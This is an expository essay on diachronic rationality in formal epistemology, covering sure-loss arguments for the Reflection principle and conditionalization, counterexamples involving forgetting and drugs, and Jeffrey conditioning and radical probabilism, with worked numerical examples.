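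Maher considers two ways to repair the sure-loss argument for Reflection. The first supposes that the agent doubts the later offer will come. She may then accept today's tickets, but her loss is no longer sure. The second assumes that rational people never expect to make choices they now disapprove of. Maher replies that this assumption just restates Reflection, so the argument would be circular. He rejects Lewis's argument for the same reasons.

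His objection works only if the later offer lapses when she refuses the first ones. Suppose the bookmaker will offer her the $0.90 ticket after "wet" whether or not she buys today's tickets. Today she thinks that ticket will be worth only $0.60, and she gives "wet" a probability of 0.5, so refusing today's tickets leaves her with an expected loss of $0.15. If he adds a cent to today's offer, she should accept it, because that makes her loss a certain $0.14. So looking ahead does not always protect her from a sure loss. But her choice today is the best available response to a belief she expects to have and already thinks mistaken, so it is hard to see that choice as a sign that today's beliefs are defective.

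Maher does keep a weaker link between Reflection and rationality. He holds that, other things being equal, an agent cannot do better by bringing about a change that violates Reflection than by bringing about one that satisfies it, but other things are not always equal. In one of his examples, you can win $1 by calling a coin toss correctly or lose $2 by calling it wrongly. You think a tip from Persi has a 0.9 probability of being right, but you know that you would become certain of whatever he told you. That certainty would violate Reflection, yet talking to him has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

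It is also questionable whether losing bets shows that an agent's beliefs are defective. Christensen (1996) reports that many people think this inference is a non sequitur, since no clever bookmaker knows their beliefs and can force them to bet. The usual answer is that the bets reveal a fault that already exists. Alan values a pair of tickets at 1.10 although it must pay exactly 1, which is a kind of inconsistency even if nobody sells him the tickets. It is harder to show that the worried organiser is inconsistent. She values a rain ticket, given "wet", at $0.60 today and will value it at $0.90 tomorrow, but she never holds both valuations at the same time.

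Christensen argued in 1991 that bets made at different times do not reveal the sort of inconsistency that bets made at one time do. This is plausible if we compare the bets to those of two people. If one neighbour gives rain 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the first for $0.60 and sell it to the second for $0.90. Together the neighbours lose $0.30, but nobody would call either of them irrational for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Christensen's view would also excuse people who *plan* to violate conditionalization. A plan belongs to one's present state of mind, so it can conflict with one's present conditional probabilities. This seems right about plans, but the worried organiser only predicts that she will give rain 0.9, and predicting one's own mistake involves no such conflict.

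Briggs and Mahtani each look for a flaw that only the argument for Reflection has. Briggs tests whether the bets would also lose money if the agent had different beliefs and would not have accepted the bets. Lewis's bets pass and van Fraassen's fail. In *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), Mahtani objected that the test gives the wrong answer if we stipulate that the agent will know what she later believes. Van Fraassen's bets then pass, although violating Reflection looks no less reasonable than before.

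Mahtani bases her own account on an analogy with logic. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes every sentence true. Similarly, she proposes that bets show incoherence only if they lose money under every interpretation of the sentences in them. Alan loses whatever "whales" means, and Lewis's bets lose whatever "wet" means. In van Fraassen's bets, the conditional ticket depends on the sentence "tomorrow I will give rain 0.9", but the bookmaker's later offer depends on what the agent then believes. The two are sure to match only if the sentence has its usual meaning. If it meant something false, the conditional sale would be void, and the uncertain organiser could lose $0.03 on one ticket but gain $0.10 on the last ticket if it rained. Mahtani concludes that the argument for Reflection fails. She leaves the argument for conditionalization open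 because it requires the bookmaker to know in advance how the agent would respond to each piece of evidence, and it is unclear whether that knowledge should be used to judge the agent's coherence.

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* points out a serious problem with her account. People bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If the words meant something else, the organiser would have made a different bet, and we could learn nothing about this bet from the result of that one.

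### Agents who do not know their own beliefs

Van Fraassen's bookmaker has to recognise tomorrow that the organiser gives rain a probability of 0.9. This seems fair because she will presumably know it herself, although people can be wrong about what they believe. Rescorla mentions a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he lacks this confidence.

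Some philosophers have given sure-loss arguments that it is irrational to be unsure of one's own probabilities. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte gives exactly 0.75 to London being a capital city, but is only 80% sure that this is her probability. She will therefore sell, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 if her probability is 0.75. It is, so she loses 0.20. Soshichi Uchii gives an argument of this kind, and Rescorla replies that it takes for granted the fact the bet is about. If a coin has landed tails and you have not seen it, a bet on heads will lose, but this is not the kind of sure loss that shows you are irrational. The reply seems correct, so we cannot simply assume that agents know their own probabilities when we assess Reflection.

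Zollman and Dorst compare two agents to show how much depends on introspection. Before a fair coin is tossed, both give heads a probability of 0.5. Each will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, and will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. The expected later probability of heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so both violate Reflection. After tails, either agent could in principle reason that heads would have made her certain, so the coin must have landed tails. The two agents fail to reason this way for different reasons.

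The non-introspective agent does not know that she is uncertain. Her later probabilities are:

| What happens | Probability of tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0 | 1 |

After tails, she assigns probability 0.5 to the coin having landed heads, in which case she would be certain of heads. She is therefore only 50% sure that she is not certain of heads.

The unstable agent always knows what she believes. To describe her, we need to split heads into H1, where she becomes certain of heads, and H2, where she stays uncertain.

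| | Tails | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later, after tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Later, in H1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later, in H2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Today she is certain that H2 will not happen, but after tails she gives it a probability of 0.5. This is not a rational response to evidence, because conditionalization never raises a probability from zero.

Zollman and Dorst test both agents in three betting set-ups. In the first, the agent posts a price for a $1 ticket on heads each day, and the bookmaker may buy or sell at that price. Today he buys one ticket from her at $0.50. If she posts $1 tomorrow, he does nothing, and she pays him $1 on heads. If she posts $0.50, the coin has landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets for a total of $1. She loses $0.50 either way.

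In the second set-up, there are no posted prices. The bookmaker proposes bets, and the agent accepts any that are fair or better by her probabilities. Today he buys ten tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back to her for $0.99. If she accepts, she must be certain of heads, so he stops there and collects on the other nine. If she refuses, he offers to sell her all ten back plus ten more for a total of $10, which is fair by her probabilities. She loses $4.99 after heads and $5 after tails.

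The unstable agent cannot avoid a sure loss against either strategy. The non-introspective agent can, because she can learn what she believes from her own behaviour. When she finds herself posting $0.50 or refusing the $0.99 ticket, she can infer that she is uncertain, and hence that the coin landed tails. But this means she stops violating Reflection as soon as she takes any action that reveals her beliefs. If she ignores the evidence from her actions, she loses for sure.

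In the third set-up the bookmaker has to choose all his bets in advance and cannot react to anything she does. He can still beat the unstable agent, with payoffs such as these:

| | Tails | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | +2 | −1 | −100 |
| Tomorrow's bet | −3 | 0 | +7 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −93 |

The first bet is worth 0.5 to her today, because she assigns H2 probability zero and so ignores the loss of 100. After tails, the second bet is worth 2 to her. No fixed set of bets guarantees a loss for the non-introspective agent. She will later either keep today's probabilities or become certain of the truth, so today she has no reason to fear her later choices.

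The unstable agent is therefore incoherent by every standard, but the verdict on the non-introspective agent depends on whether the bookmaker may learn from her behaviour. Zollman and Dorst don't settle this. They point out that she could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and assigning heads a probability of 0.5 whatever happened. This would make her less well informed without improving any of her decisions, so violating Reflection may be better when she cannot work out her own beliefs.

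She can remain ignorant of her beliefs only if her actions are an unreliable guide to them, which is plausible for people. Random noise between belief and action may lead someone who is 40% confident to take an even bet, and she then can't infer her exact confidence from the bet. But noise also undermines the sure-loss argument itself. Someone who gives 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails would normally buy both tickets and lose, but with enough noise she will sometimes refuse one, so even her incoherent beliefs don't guarantee a loss.

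### When the bookmaker can be wrong

Rescorla allows for mistakes by the bookmaker as well as the agent. Suppose the uncertain organiser comes to give rain a probability of 0.9, but the bookmaker thinks she has stayed calm and doesn't offer the last ticket. If it stays dry, she keeps the $0.60 from the conditional sale and the $0.27 from the other ticket. Van Fraassen's strategy therefore guarantees a loss only if the bookmaker is right about her beliefs.

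Lewis's strategy has a similar weakness, but Rescorla shows how to repair it. Suppose the worried organiser and the bookmaker may both mishear the forecast in the same way. The bookmaker makes tomorrow's rain ticket conditional on the forecaster having actually announced "wet", and offers it regardless of what they think they heard. If the organiser thinks she heard "dry", she expects the sale to be called off, so she has no objection to it. She still loses $0.15 in every case.

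No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that someone who obeys the rules of probability and conditionalizes cannot face a sure loss in these situations, even if she violates Reflection. She can conditionalize and still violate Reflection because she can be wrong about her own beliefs. For example, she might become certain that she now gives rain a probability of 0.9 and, by conditionalizing on this, actually give it 0.6. This state is strange, but the theorem also covers ordinary evidence such as forecasts. Rescorla concludes that sure-loss arguments favour conditionalization over its rivals in a way that they do not favour Reflection, though he takes no position on whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds. His result does not apply to the worried organiser, who doesn't conditionalize.

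Van Fraassen had already defended Reflection without sure-loss arguments in 1995. In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2022), his reply to Rescorla, he defends the principles Rescorla rejects, treating them as practical requirements on how people manage their opinions. He allows that Rescorla's results have value on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. Zollman and Dorst discuss another of van Fraassen's arguments, that a person who did not know her own probabilities could say, absurdly, "It's 40% likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is." They answer that this sounds absurd only if she knows that her first words reliably express her belief. It is not odd to say, "If I had to guess, I'd say I think it's 40% likely, but I'm not sure."

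Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) gives a more general argument in which the bookmaker never has to find out what the agent has come to believe. Its principle, Weak General Reflection, requires the agent's current probabilities to be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities the agent might have later, with the same weights for every proposition. Unlike the expectation form of Reflection, it does not require the weights to match how likely each later set is.

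The worried organiser violates this principle, because she gives rain 0.4 today and will give it 0.5 or 0.9 tomorrow. The bookmaker can buy a ticket on rain from her for $0.40 today and sell it back for $0.50 tomorrow, whatever the forecast. She loses at least $0.10, and he needs to know only the range of beliefs she might have. Pettigrew proves that a fixed strategy of this kind exists against an agent if and only if the agent violates the principle. The uncertain organiser satisfies it if the bets concern only the forecast and the weather, because her probabilities today are an average of the ones she would have if she stayed calm.

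Conditionalization follows from Pettigrew's principle if the agent is certain of a different piece of evidence in each of its possible later states. E has nonzero probability only in the state where the agent is certain of E, so that state's weight in the average must be P₀(E). Then P₀(A and E) = P₀(E) × P₁(A), where P₁(A) is the probability of A in that state. Dividing by P₀(E) gives the conditionalization rule, P₁(A) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E). The derivation does not require E to be true.

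If your present and later beliefs violate the principle, they are irrational in combination, though each may be rational on its own. When an agent foresees an impairment, we can blame the later beliefs alone. Pettigrew is more troubled by a case in which neither belief seems at fault. Suppose the same evidence permits two reasonable opinions, and you know that you favour the more extreme one in the evening, when you are stressed, and the milder one after a night's sleep. You learn nothing overnight, so the change you foresee violates the principle and lets a bookmaker profit from you every day. Pettigrew has no firm view on whether this makes you irrational.

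## Forgetting, drugs and other changes for the worse

Critics of Reflection have relied more on examples than on bets. In these examples, someone foresees having a later belief that it would be foolish to adopt now. Different things go wrong in different examples, and a repaired principle has to handle them all.

### Four counterexamples

Before his ship reaches the sirens, Ulysses knows that their song will convince him to steer towards them. Suppose he is sure that he will then give a probability of 0.95 to their island being safe. Reflection requires him to give it 0.95 now, although he knows what happened to earlier crews. The assumption that the agent will conditionalize fails here. A beautiful song is no evidence of safety by Ulysses' present conditional probabilities, but he will treat it as evidence once he hears it.

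Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who is certain that she will take it tomorrow should be 0.99 confident today that she will be able to fly. Briggs points out that the drug could work in two ways. It might make her overrate her evidence, in which case she fails to conditionalize, like Ulysses. Or it might make her certain of something false that would support the belief if it were true, such as a demonstration she only hallucinated, in which case she conditionalizes perfectly, but on a falsehood. The derivation of Reflection from conditionalization weights each later belief by the probability that the evidence for it is true. This equals the probability that the agent will acquire the evidence only if she never mistakes a falsehood for something she has learned.

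William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget this but still remember that you eat spaghetti at about 10% of your dinners. You will then give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it tonight, and Reflection requires you to give the same probability now, even though you can see the spaghetti. Your later reasoning will be good, given what you still remember, but the example violates the assumption that evidence only accumulates. Conditionalization cannot represent forgetting, so you expect not to conditionalize.

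In Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La case (2003), monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by sea, they will replace your memories on arrival with memories of a mountain journey. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path you are certain of your route. But you can foresee that when you arrive, your credence that you came by the mountains will drop to 0.5, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. Nobody tampers with your memory on the mountain route, so you will lose your certainty only because of what the monks would have done if the coin had landed tails. You learn nothing on arrival that bears on your route, so conditionalization requires you to stay certain. As in the spaghetti case, you expect not to conditionalize, but here philosophers disagree about whether you would be making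 a mistake.

Not every foreseen loss of confidence is a counterexample. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. Briggs argues that the scientist should lower her confidence now, rather than wait for the contrary evidence, if she expects that evidence to be genuine and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly.

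### Correcting for foreseen errors

Briggs first restricts Reflection to agents who are certain of two things: that they will update by their present conditional probabilities, and that whatever they become certain of will be true. This Qualified Reflection follows from the rules of probability, given introspection, a partition of possible evidence and certainty that conditionalization is the right way to update. But it gives no advice to anyone with the slightest doubt about their future judgment, which includes nearly everyone. Briggs therefore adds a version that corrects for the errors an agent expects, called Distorted Reflection:

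P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here r is the later probability the agent foresees, and D is how much too high the agent expects it to be:

D = the sum, over every W, of [r − P₀(A given W)] × P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r).

Each W combines one piece of evidence the agent might get with the fact that it ends up giving A the probability r. P₀(A given W) is how likely the agent now thinks A is in that case, so the bracket is the overestimate in that case. P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r) is how likely W is if the agent ends up at r. D is therefore an average overestimate, and it is negative if the agent expects to underestimate A's probability.

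Briggs works through a version of Maher's example about Persi, whose report on a coin toss you know you will believe completely. Here you are 90% sure that he knows how the fair coin landed. If he doesn't, he will guess, and he talks faster when he is guessing. There are two ways you might become certain of heads. He might report heads slowly, which has a probability of 0.45 and would mean that the coin did land heads. Or he might report it quickly, which has a probability of 0.05 and would leave heads at 0.5. In total you have a 0.5 chance of becoming certain of heads, so

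D = (1 − 1) × 0.45/0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.05/0.5 = 0.05.

On the supposition that you will become certain of heads, you should now give heads 0.95.

The correction can be much larger. In one of Briggs's versions of the LSQ case, only hearing the voice of God announce it from the clouds could justify being 0.99 confident of flying, and the drug makes people believe they have heard this. Suppose the voice has a probability of 0.001, and so does flying without it. If your probability of being drugged is 0.1, learning that you will be 0.99 confident of flying should raise your present probability of flying only to about 0.01. If your probability of being drugged is 0.001, learning this should raise it to about 0.5, because the drug and the voice are then about equally likely explanations of your later belief.

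Distorted Reflection cannot have counterexamples, because it is a theorem. The definition of D implies that D equals r − P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r), so the principle is true of anyone who obeys the rules of probability. Briggs says this and compares the principle to Bayes' theorem, which is also useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into easier parts. But an agent can't use the principle to discover that its view of itself is wrong. A man who wrongly thinks alcohol has no effect on his judgment will set D to zero and still satisfy the principle.

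D also depends on what the agent thinks of the change. In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a PhD at a university where she expects to become 90% confident that God exists. She should defer to that later belief if she thinks the university will teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, but not if she thinks it will ruin her standards.

### Deferring to the better state

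Spohn makes this judgment the centre of his principle. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, he observes that Reflection covers only changes for the better, and adds a counterpart for changes for the worse. An agent who has forgotten something or become confused should defer to its earlier self:

P₁(A given that the earlier probabilities were P₀) = P₀(A).

You can apply this backward-looking principle even if you don't remember what you used to believe. Suppose you have forgotten whether your dental appointment is on Tuesday or Wednesday. You think there is a 0.7 probability that yesterday you were certain it was Tuesday, and a 0.3 probability that you were certain it was Wednesday. Your probability for Tuesday should now be 0.7, the weighted average of the probabilities you might have had. It would be incoherent to think that the appointment is probably on Wednesday but that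 yesterday, when you still knew the day, you were probably sure it was Tuesday.

Spohn's full principle combines the two directions. When an agent compares its present state with another of its states, past or future, it should use the probabilities of whichever it judges superior. In the spaghetti and LSQ cases, the present state is superior, so the agent should stick with it. Spohn leaves open whether experiences such as a gut feeling or an epiphany improve one's beliefs, because people can disagree about that and still accept the principle.

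The principle covers every change only if one of the two states is always superior, which Spohn calls the no-neutrality condition. He argues that an agent who was indifferent between today's opinion and a different one tomorrow would have to regard the change as arbitrary and therefore unwelcome. If you are now firmly convinced that you will be healthy next year, you can't be neutral about waking up tomorrow convinced of the opposite without having learned anything. He also suggests a deeper reason: beliefs are judged by only one standard, truth. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

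The view that arbitrary changes are always for the worse seems weakest in cases like the one that troubled Pettigrew, where someone favours the more extreme of two reasonable opinions every evening and the milder one every morning. On this view, the overnight change implies that the evening state is better, while the change back during the day implies that the morning state is better. These conclusions contradict each other unless the verdict depends on the time of day when the person gives it.

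Some changes are better in one respect and worse in another. You might learn that you are meeting the president on Friday and at the same time forget that you had promised the same hour to the vice president. Spohn treats this as two changes, one good and one bad, which raises a problem he doesn't solve. If you first forget something and then learn something else, your final state will lack evidence you have now but include evidence you don't, so your present self can neither trust it nor dismiss it. Spohn says you would have to work out what you would believe if you learned the new thing without forgetting the old one.

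That is easy if the agent has probabilities for all the combinations. Suppose the calm organiser has just heard "wet", so she gives rain 0.6. She will forget the announcement overnight and return to 0.4. In the morning she will look at a barometer that is three times as likely to be falling if rain is coming as if it isn't, whatever the forecaster said. If it is falling, she will go from 0.4 to 0.67. If she still remembered the announcement, she would go from 0.6 to 0.82. So if she learns today that she will give rain 0.67 tomorrow, she should now give it 0.82, which is higher than both her present 0.6 and her later 0.67. Distorted Reflection gives this result with a D of −0.15. The difficulty Spohn describes arises for agents who can't say as precisely what they will forget or how it bears on what they will learn. He thinks the same difficulty affects people who draw a conclusion from good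 evidence and are then told that their brains may be short of oxygen.

### Must an agent answer to its past?

Both repairs assume that an agent's earlier and later states rationally constrain each other in a way that different people's states do not. Hedden denies this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that what you ought to believe now never depends directly on what you believed before, and that your beliefs about your own past and future opinions should count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

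Hedden begins with an apparent objection. Frank, a physicist, changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. He seems irrational, but a conference of physicists who disagree about the same question does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same. He assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, a thesis called Uniqueness, so Frank's evidence can support at most one of his opinions.

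The first of Hedden's two main arguments concerns a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Conditionalization is a rule for how a person's new beliefs should relate to her old ones, so we can apply it to the copy in Los Angeles only if we know whether she is the same person as the traveller. Hedden finds it absurd that the copy must settle the metaphysics of personal identity before she can decide what to believe about physics. The second argument is that rationality means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. A traveller who arrives in Shangri-La has a memory that she would have had whichever route she took, and she knows that the coin was fair, so she should give the mountain route a probability of 0.5.

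Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule that an agent should start from the uniquely rational prior probabilities and conditionalize them on all the evidence it has *now*. If evidence only accumulates, this gives the same results as ordinary conditionalization. If the agent forgets something, its beliefs follow the evidence that remains. He replaces Reflection with a rule that an agent should defer to anyone it believes has more evidence and assesses that evidence rationally, whether that is a weather forecaster or itself next week.

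Much of Hedden's view depends on Uniqueness. Spohn replies that defenders of Uniqueness should say what the uniquely rational priors are, and Hedden concedes that no short list of formal rules has picked them out. Hedden's view has another consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose a racial prejudice makes a man forget all the evidence against some claim, and he then loses the prejudice. Hedden says that the man's belief in the claim is now rational, if unfortunate.

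Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that its present evidence no longer supports. In his main example, you spend a week building a duplicate of your own brain in a vat. On Friday you switch it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence consists of experiences and apparent memories, it no longer favours the hypothesis that you are the ordinary person over the hypothesis that you are the brain, so a view like Hedden's seems to require you to give each a probability of about 0.5. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person. You knew on Monday everything you would learn by Friday, and none of it gave you any reason for doubt.

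He adds that dropping the belief would foreseeably take you further from the truth and cost you money. Suppose you make an exact copy of your body and surroundings. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday, unsure whether you are the copy, you sell it back for $0.60. You could also deceive yourself on purpose. If you found a lump in your neck that might be cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you in which the lump is harmless. You would then be confident that you were one of the copies and had nothing to worry about.

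Hedden's answer to the bet resembles the earlier comparison with two neighbours who disagree about rain. He likens a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who both end up worse off although neither is irrational. His comparison does not help with the lump, where one self could arrange, on a single day, to believe whatever it likes.

Schwarz's next case challenges another possible reply, that real memories count as evidence but a duplicate's false ones don't. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, the experimenter will put you overnight into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. If the treasure is in the blue chest, nobody interferes, and on Wednesday your real memories rule out the other two. If it is in the red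 or the green chest, you have only one real memory of an empty chest, which leaves blue at 1/2. Your probability for blue therefore rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is. Its expected value on Wednesday is 2/3, not the 1/3 that the martingale property requires.

Schwarz's own advice is to give each chest a probability of 1/3 on Wednesday, because you know that your beliefs by then will not depend on what you saw. If the monks of Shangri-La overwrite travellers' minds this thoroughly, the same reasoning gives the mountain route a probability of 0.5, which is Hedden's answer. But Schwarz says that if the experimenter only implanted vivid memories, you should ignore them and keep your earlier belief. Likewise, a mountain traveller could stay certain of her route if the monks only implant vivid memories.

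Schwarz thinks Hedden's general argument rests on a misreading of what conditionalization requires. The rule governs how a state of belief should develop, and doesn't require your later self to look up its old probabilities and adopt them. A process can go right or wrong whether or not anyone can inspect its earlier stages. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think one is left. Schwarz holds that we can't explain this without saying that you should retain what you saw a moment ago. He accepts that an ideally rational agent would never forget, but thinks that creatures with limited memories may do well to discard some information.

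Schwarz seems right about the brain in the vat, since nothing there forces you to give up a true belief you still have. His account is weaker on who inherits the belief. In another of his cases, a machine splits a person into many copies, and he says all of them should carry on from the original's beliefs, whatever the truth about personal identity. Yet the brain in the vat must not inherit your confidence that you are an ordinary person, and he admits the difference between the two cases is not obvious. Hedden had already objected to replacing identity with psychological continuity, which comes in degrees and has no clear bearing on what is true.

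The dispute also affects the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake someone once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Schwarz has argued on his blog that the most plausible probability for her to give heads when she wakes is 1/2 if rational beliefs must depend on earlier ones, and 1/3 if they need not.

### Judging one's own reliability

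An agent planning ahead can often avoid this dispute, because it still has the evidence it will lose. Hedden and Schwarz would both tell the spaghetti eater to ignore her later credence of 0.1. She has to judge which of her states to trust, and all the principles above take that judgment as an input. Briggs needs it to calculate D, Spohn needs it to decide which state is superior, and Hedden needs it to decide who counts as an expert.

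Sometimes an agent can base the judgment on its record. If the worried organiser finds that it rained on 60% of the mornings when she gave rain a probability of 0.9, she has good evidence that her 0.9 should be 0.6. She can use this evidence today, and tomorrow too if she stays calm enough to consult it. But some impairments affect the judgment along with the belief. Hedden mentions a man who knows before going out that he will get drunk and overestimate his ability to drive. While sober, he rightly dismisses that later opinion. Once drunk, he may think his judgment is as good as ever. Under Spohn's principle, which lets the agent decide which state is superior, he should then ignore his earlier warning. To benefit from the warning, he has to act on it while sober, for instance by leaving his car at home.

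## Changing one's mind through uncertain evidence or thought alone

Ulysses, the drug taker and the spaghetti eater all expect to violate conditionalization because something will go wrong with their judgment or memory. But an agent can also depart from the rule while reasoning well, either because its evidence is too vague to make it certain of anything or because it changes its mind just by thinking.

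### A forecast by candlelight

Suppose the forecaster writes "wet" or "dry" on a card, and the power fails before the calm organiser can read it. She glimpses the card by candlelight and thinks it probably says "wet", so her probability for "wet" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She can't conditionalize on either word because she is certain of neither. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose own example was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight, proposed a rule for such cases. The organiser should average what she would believe after each word, using her new probabilities for the words as weights:

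P₁(rain) = P₁("wet") × P₀(rain given "wet") + P₁("dry") × P₀(rain given "dry") = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

For a partition E₁, E₂ and so on, Jeffrey's rule is

P₁(A) = the sum of P₁(Eᵢ) × P₀(A given Eᵢ).

If one of the E's reaches probability 1, this is ordinary conditionalization.

The rule is valid if the experience does not change the conditional probabilities, so that P₁(A given Eᵢ) = P₀(A given Eᵢ) for every Eᵢ. Philosophers call this condition rigidity. The organiser meets it if the glimpse gives her evidence about the weather only through the word on the card. If the candle also lit up raindrops on the window, her probability for rain given "dry" should rise above 0.2, and the rule would give the wrong answer. Ordinary conditionalization also requires rigidity. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, holds that conditioning on a proposition is right exactly when you now fully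 believe it and the update does not change its relevance to any other proposition.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.8 as given, but what someone should conclude from a glimpse, and how confidently, depends on what they already believe. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of a person who knows that a tablecloth is green but is unsure about the lighting. Looking at the cloth may directly change only their opinion of the lighting, whereas someone who knows the lighting would learn about the colour.

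Repeated glimpses cause a related difficulty, because their order can affect the result. If one glimpse sets "wet" to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.6, the organiser ends at 0.6, but in the reverse order she ends at 0.8. Judea Pearl preferred to describe such evidence by its strength, which is how many times as likely the glimpse is given "wet" as given "dry". A glimpse of strength four takes her from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent glimpse of the same strength takes her to 16/17, or about 0.94. Strengths can be multiplied in any order, which makes it easier for an agent to predict its response to a series of vague observations.

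Jonathan Weisberg objected that rigidity prevents an agent from later discounting an experience. Suppose that before the glimpse the organiser gives probability 0.1 to the light being too poor to tell the two words apart. Jeffrey's rule, applied to "wet" and "dry", keeps the probability of poor light at 0.1 given either word. The word and the light therefore remain independent, so if she later learns that the light was that poor, she will still give "wet" 0.8, although she ought to go back to 0.5.

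*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) replies that Weisberg's argument depends on a strong assumption about which partition is rigid. The organiser can instead use a partition that includes the light:

| Possibility | Before the glimpse | After it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wet", good light | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| "Dry", good light | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "Wet", poor light | 0.05 | 0.05 |
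| "Dry", poor light | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Wet" still rises to 0.8, but it returns to 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 if she learns that the light was poor. This solves the problem, provided that she realises the light matters at the time she updates.

### What coherence requires without certainty

Jeffrey's rule was part of a wider view he called radical probabilism. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had held that there can be no probability without certainty, because probabilities must come from conditioning on evidence that is certain. Jeffrey rejected this. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, his view also denies that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point. Jeffrey didn't think rigidity always holds, so even his own rule is only one way a reasonable person might change their mind.

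A defender of conditionalization could reply that the organiser is certain of how the card looked to her. But to conditionalize on that, she would need a proposition that captures how it looked, and she would need to have already had probabilities conditional on that proposition. People rarely have either. The reply is stronger for a machine whose camera delivers a definite string of bits.

*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) shows that changes in belief have a good deal of structure even when no proposition becomes certain. Skyrms treats probabilities as market prices and assumes nothing about how they change. In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with $2 of the proceeds and keep the third dollar.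 Tomorrow her apples will be worth at least $2, which is more than the $1 she needs to buy the orange she owes. Such a profit is possible exactly when today's list of prices is not a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with non-negative weights.

If the goods are tickets that pay $1 when some proposition is true, their prices are probabilities. A ticket on a certainty is worth $1 on both days, so the weights must add up to 1, and the condition becomes the weighted average in Pettigrew's principle. Skyrms then adds tickets on tomorrow's prices. One ticket might pay $1 if tomorrow's probability for rain is 0.52, and another $1 if that is so and it rains. Tomorrow either both will be worthless, or the first will be worth $1 and the second $0.52. Today the second must therefore cost 0.52 times as much as the first, which is the conditional form of Reflection, and the expectation form follows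 from it. Like other sure-loss arguments, this one assumes that the agent will trade at its stated prices, but it doesn't require the agent to list what it might learn.

An agent can follow Jeffrey's rule and still violate this requirement. Suppose the organiser expects the glimpse to leave her with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.4 for "wet", and considers the two equally likely. By Jeffrey's rule, she will then give rain a probability of 0.52 or 0.36. The averages are 0.6 for "wet" and 0.44 for rain, but her current probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. If the two possibilities for "wet" were 0.8 and 0.2, both averages would equal her current probabilities.

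Skyrms also shows when coherence supports Jeffrey's rule. Suppose someone will read the card aloud an hour after the glimpse, and until then the organiser will learn only about the word on it. After the reading, she will give rain a probability of 0.6 if the word is "wet" and 0.2 if it is not. Her probability for rain after the glimpse must be the average of these, weighted by her probability for each word at that time, so if she gives "wet" 0.8, she must give rain 0.52. The argument fails if she might learn about anything besides the word from the glimpse. Skyrms points out that the argument for ordinary conditionalization fails in the same way if the agent might learn more than the proposition it becomes certain of.

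When there are finitely many possibilities, any change of belief that raises no probability from zero fits Jeffrey's rule if the partition lists every possibility separately, so the rule excludes none of these changes. It is informative only when the agent can say that its experience bore on a coarser partition, such as "wet" and "dry".

Over infinitely many days, coherence also requires an agent to expect its beliefs to settle down. If its probability for some proposition kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a bookmaker could repeatedly buy bets on that proposition from the agent when its probability was low and sell them back at a profit when it was high. Skyrms derives this result from a standard theorem about martingales, which assumes that the agent accepts infinitely many bets at once. He credits Zabell, in *It All Adds Up*, with a version that needs only finitely many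 bets at each time.

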